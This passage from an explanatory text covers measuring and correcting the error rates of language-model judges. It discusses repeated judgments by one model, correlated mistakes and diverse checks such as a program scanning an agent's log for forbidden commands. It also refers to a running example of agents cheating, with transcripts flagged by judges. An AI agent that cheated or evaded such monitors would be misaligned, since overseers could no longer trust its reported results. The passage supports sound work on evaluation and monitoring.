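*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies a related method to a single language model that judges each item several times. If the judgments of an item are independent given its true class, three per item are enough to estimate both error rates, provided that the model accepts correct items more often than incorrect ones. One small model barely met this condition, accepting about 88% of correct items and 79% of incorrect ones. But repeated judgments by one model are likely to share its mistakes, so the paper develops a version that allows for correlated judgments.

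Evaluators can make shared errors less likely by choosing tests that work differently, such as a language-model judge and a program that searches the agent's log for forbidden commands. If both tests have to be language models, two from different families are a better choice than two from the same family. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, five open models disagreed about twice as much across families as within them.

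Checking a random sample by hand is safer still. In the cheating example, a sample of about 220 of the second agent's transcripts would include roughly 200 honest ones. Judge 1 would flag about 25 of these, a false positive rate of 12.5%. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 17%, which excludes the method's estimate of 5%.
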